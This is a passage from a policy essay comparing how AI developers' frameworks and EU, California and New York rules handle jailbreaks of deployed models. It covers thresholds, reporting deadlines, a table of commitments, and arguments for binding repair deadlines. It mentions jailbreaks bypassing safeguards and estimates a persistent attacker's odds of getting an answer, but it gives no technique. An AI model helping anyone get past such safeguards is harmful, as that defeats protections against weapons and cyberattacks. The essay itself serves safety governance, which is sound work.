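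xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, came closer to a number. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 made it a condition of deployment that the model answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. This is a real threshold on a measurable rate, and an outsider with the same test questions could check it. But it is a condition for deployment rather than a response to attacks on a model already in use. One in 20 is also generous to a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 14 times would have about an even chance of getting an answer.

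### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act has special duties for the most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined, although the Act itself still applies to Meta. A company that has signed must report a serious incident when it learns that its model was involved, or probably was. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

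| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model itself | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

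These deadlines are clear, but they may rarely apply to jailbreaks, because a developer cannot report an involvement it doesn't know about.

The code separately requires a company to update its risk assessment if it has reason to believe that its case for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. Serious incidents and near misses can provide such a reason, so a universal jailbreak that testers find before criminals use it could be enough, even if no one has been harmed. If the company then judges the risk unacceptable, it must reduce it, if necessary by restricting or withdrawing the model. This duty depends on the company's own judgement and has no fixed deadline beyond a reasonable time. Even without such a reason, companies must generally update the assessment for their most capable models every six months.

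*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, shows how a developer might write this into a policy. The template is based mainly on the code, and METR does not present it as ideal. For a model that could help novices build a biological or chemical weapon, it requires the developer to verify before release that "thousands of hours" of red-teaming cannot find a universal jailbreak. A model would clearly fail that standard if testers found a jailbreak in six hours, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. A developer could turn the requirement into a trigger by repeating the test after release and promising to act on the result.

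California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Misuse generally qualifies only once a catastrophic risk has caused actual harm, so a jailbreak that has not yet hurt anybody falls well short of the reporting threshold. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

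New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is similar to California's law, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither state requires a developer to fix the model by a certain date.

Suppose six people use a new jailbreak to get working attack code, and the developer confirms all six cases within a week, before anyone has used the code. California's law doesn't require a report, but a company that has signed the EU code may have to reconsider its risk assessment. If one of the six then attacks a hospital and a patient dies, the company must report the death in the EU within ten days of learning that its model probably played a role. One death is far below California's threshold for misuse. The number of confirmed bypasses doesn't affect the deadline in either place.

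### The commitments side by side

The following table breaks the main commitments down into the parts of a trigger. A dash means that the commitment leaves that part open.

| Commitment | Quantity | Threshold | Deadline | Action | Decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 safeguards report | Changes that weaken the case for the safeguards | A "material" effect | 30 days | Investigate and correct | Responsible Scaling Officer |
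| Anthropic, June 2026 promise | Severity of a jailbreak | Most severe class | Start immediately after confirmation | Preliminary mitigations | — |
| Anthropic, current scaling policy | Robustness of classifiers | No weaker than the first version | — | Maintain or improve them | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Capability of the model | High or Critical | Before release, or during development if Critical | Add safeguards or halt | Leadership |
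| OpenAI, governance framework | Possible safety incidents | — | — | Contain the incident and address its cause | Response teams |
| xAI, 2025 framework | Share of restricted requests answered | One in 20 | Before deployment | Get below the threshold | xAI |
| EU code, incidents | Serious incidents | One | 2 to 15 days | Report | Provider |
| EU code, risk assessment | Reasons to doubt that the risk is acceptable | "Materially" undermined | — | Reassess, and fix if the risk is unacceptable | Provider |
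| California | Critical safety incidents | One | 15 days or 24 hours | Report | Developer |
| New York, from 2027 | Critical safety incidents | One | 72 hours | Report | Developer |

Most of the dashes are in the deadline column, in rows that call for a repair. The three rows with a threshold of one incident all have a firm deadline, but the required action is a report. Only Anthropic's 2025 report combines a fixed number of days with a duty to correct something, and its threshold depends on what the company considers material. The June promise doesn't specify who confirms the severity.

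Each commitment is triggered either by a single incident or by a general judgement, and none sets a threshold of more than one incident. A developer that noticed six, 60 or 600 bypasses of moderate severity would have no published number for deciding whether they amounted to an emergency.

### The argument over binding numbers

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, argued for firmer terms in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025). He thought the new framework was better organised than the old one, but objected that its sections on safeguards generally didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The same objection applies to Anthropic's "material" changes. An auditor can check whether a company acted within 30 days of its sixth confirmed bypass, but if the threshold is a material change,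 the auditor can check only that somebody considered whether a change was material.

Binding rules also make a government's behaviour more predictable. After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic complained that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" and asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in such a standard, having lost its best commercial model for more than two weeks. Its customers would also benefit, because they could estimate how likely they were to lose a service.

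Anthropic also provides the best-documented case for discretion, because it tried specific rules and abandoned several. An early version of its policy required it to use 1% of a model's computing budget to draw out dangerous capabilities in tests, and to keep a sixfold safety buffer below its capability thresholds. It dropped both requirements in 2024, explaining that new research can make specific methods outdated. It also extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because staff were spending their time on frequent tests instead of better ones. In 2026 it called detailed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid".

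These are good reasons not to commit to the details of a test for years, but weaker reasons not to set a deadline for fixing a jailbreak. The abandoned numbers all concerned how to evaluate a model, and a better evaluation method can quickly make such numbers obsolete. A promise to block a severe jailbreak within 72 hours does not depend on any particular method, and the company could publicly revise it if it proved unrealistic.

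Competition is another argument for discretion. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument is weaker for most jailbreaks, because retraining a classifier usually takes days, whereas a pause in development might last months and a company could lose its lead. It is stronger when the only adequate response is to withdraw a model, since customers could move to a competitor's model that is just as easy to jailbreak.

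The better arguments against a fixed count are that a dangerous new technique may deserve a response at the first case and that attackers can stay just below a known threshold. But attackers gain much less from knowing a deadline. If a developer commits to blocking any severe jailbreak within 72 hours of a credible report, attackers know how long a jailbreak can last once it is reported, but not how to keep it from being reported. A developer can therefore publish binding deadlines and the names of the people responsible for meeting them, even if it keeps some discretion over the count.

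Developers have a legal reason not to volunteer such numbers. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company that promises a fix in 72 hours and takes 80 may have to pay, but a promise to respond "as appropriate" is almost impossible to break. The penalty is small for a company of this size, though the public finding that it broke its safety rules could do more harm. The law therefore makes precise promises more credible but also discourages companies from making them.

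A legal minimum would remove that disadvantage, because every developer would face the same deadline. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments agree on safeguards now and strengthen the rules as they gain experience. Applied to jailbreaks, the first version could give developers 24 hours to assess the severity of a credible report and ten days to block the most serious jailbreaks. Ten days is the upper end of what Anthropic says it can often achieve by adjusting its classifiers. Developers would also have to record how long each fix took. After a year, regulators could use this data to decide whether ten days was too long, and the public would have its first comparable figures on how quickly companies fix their models.
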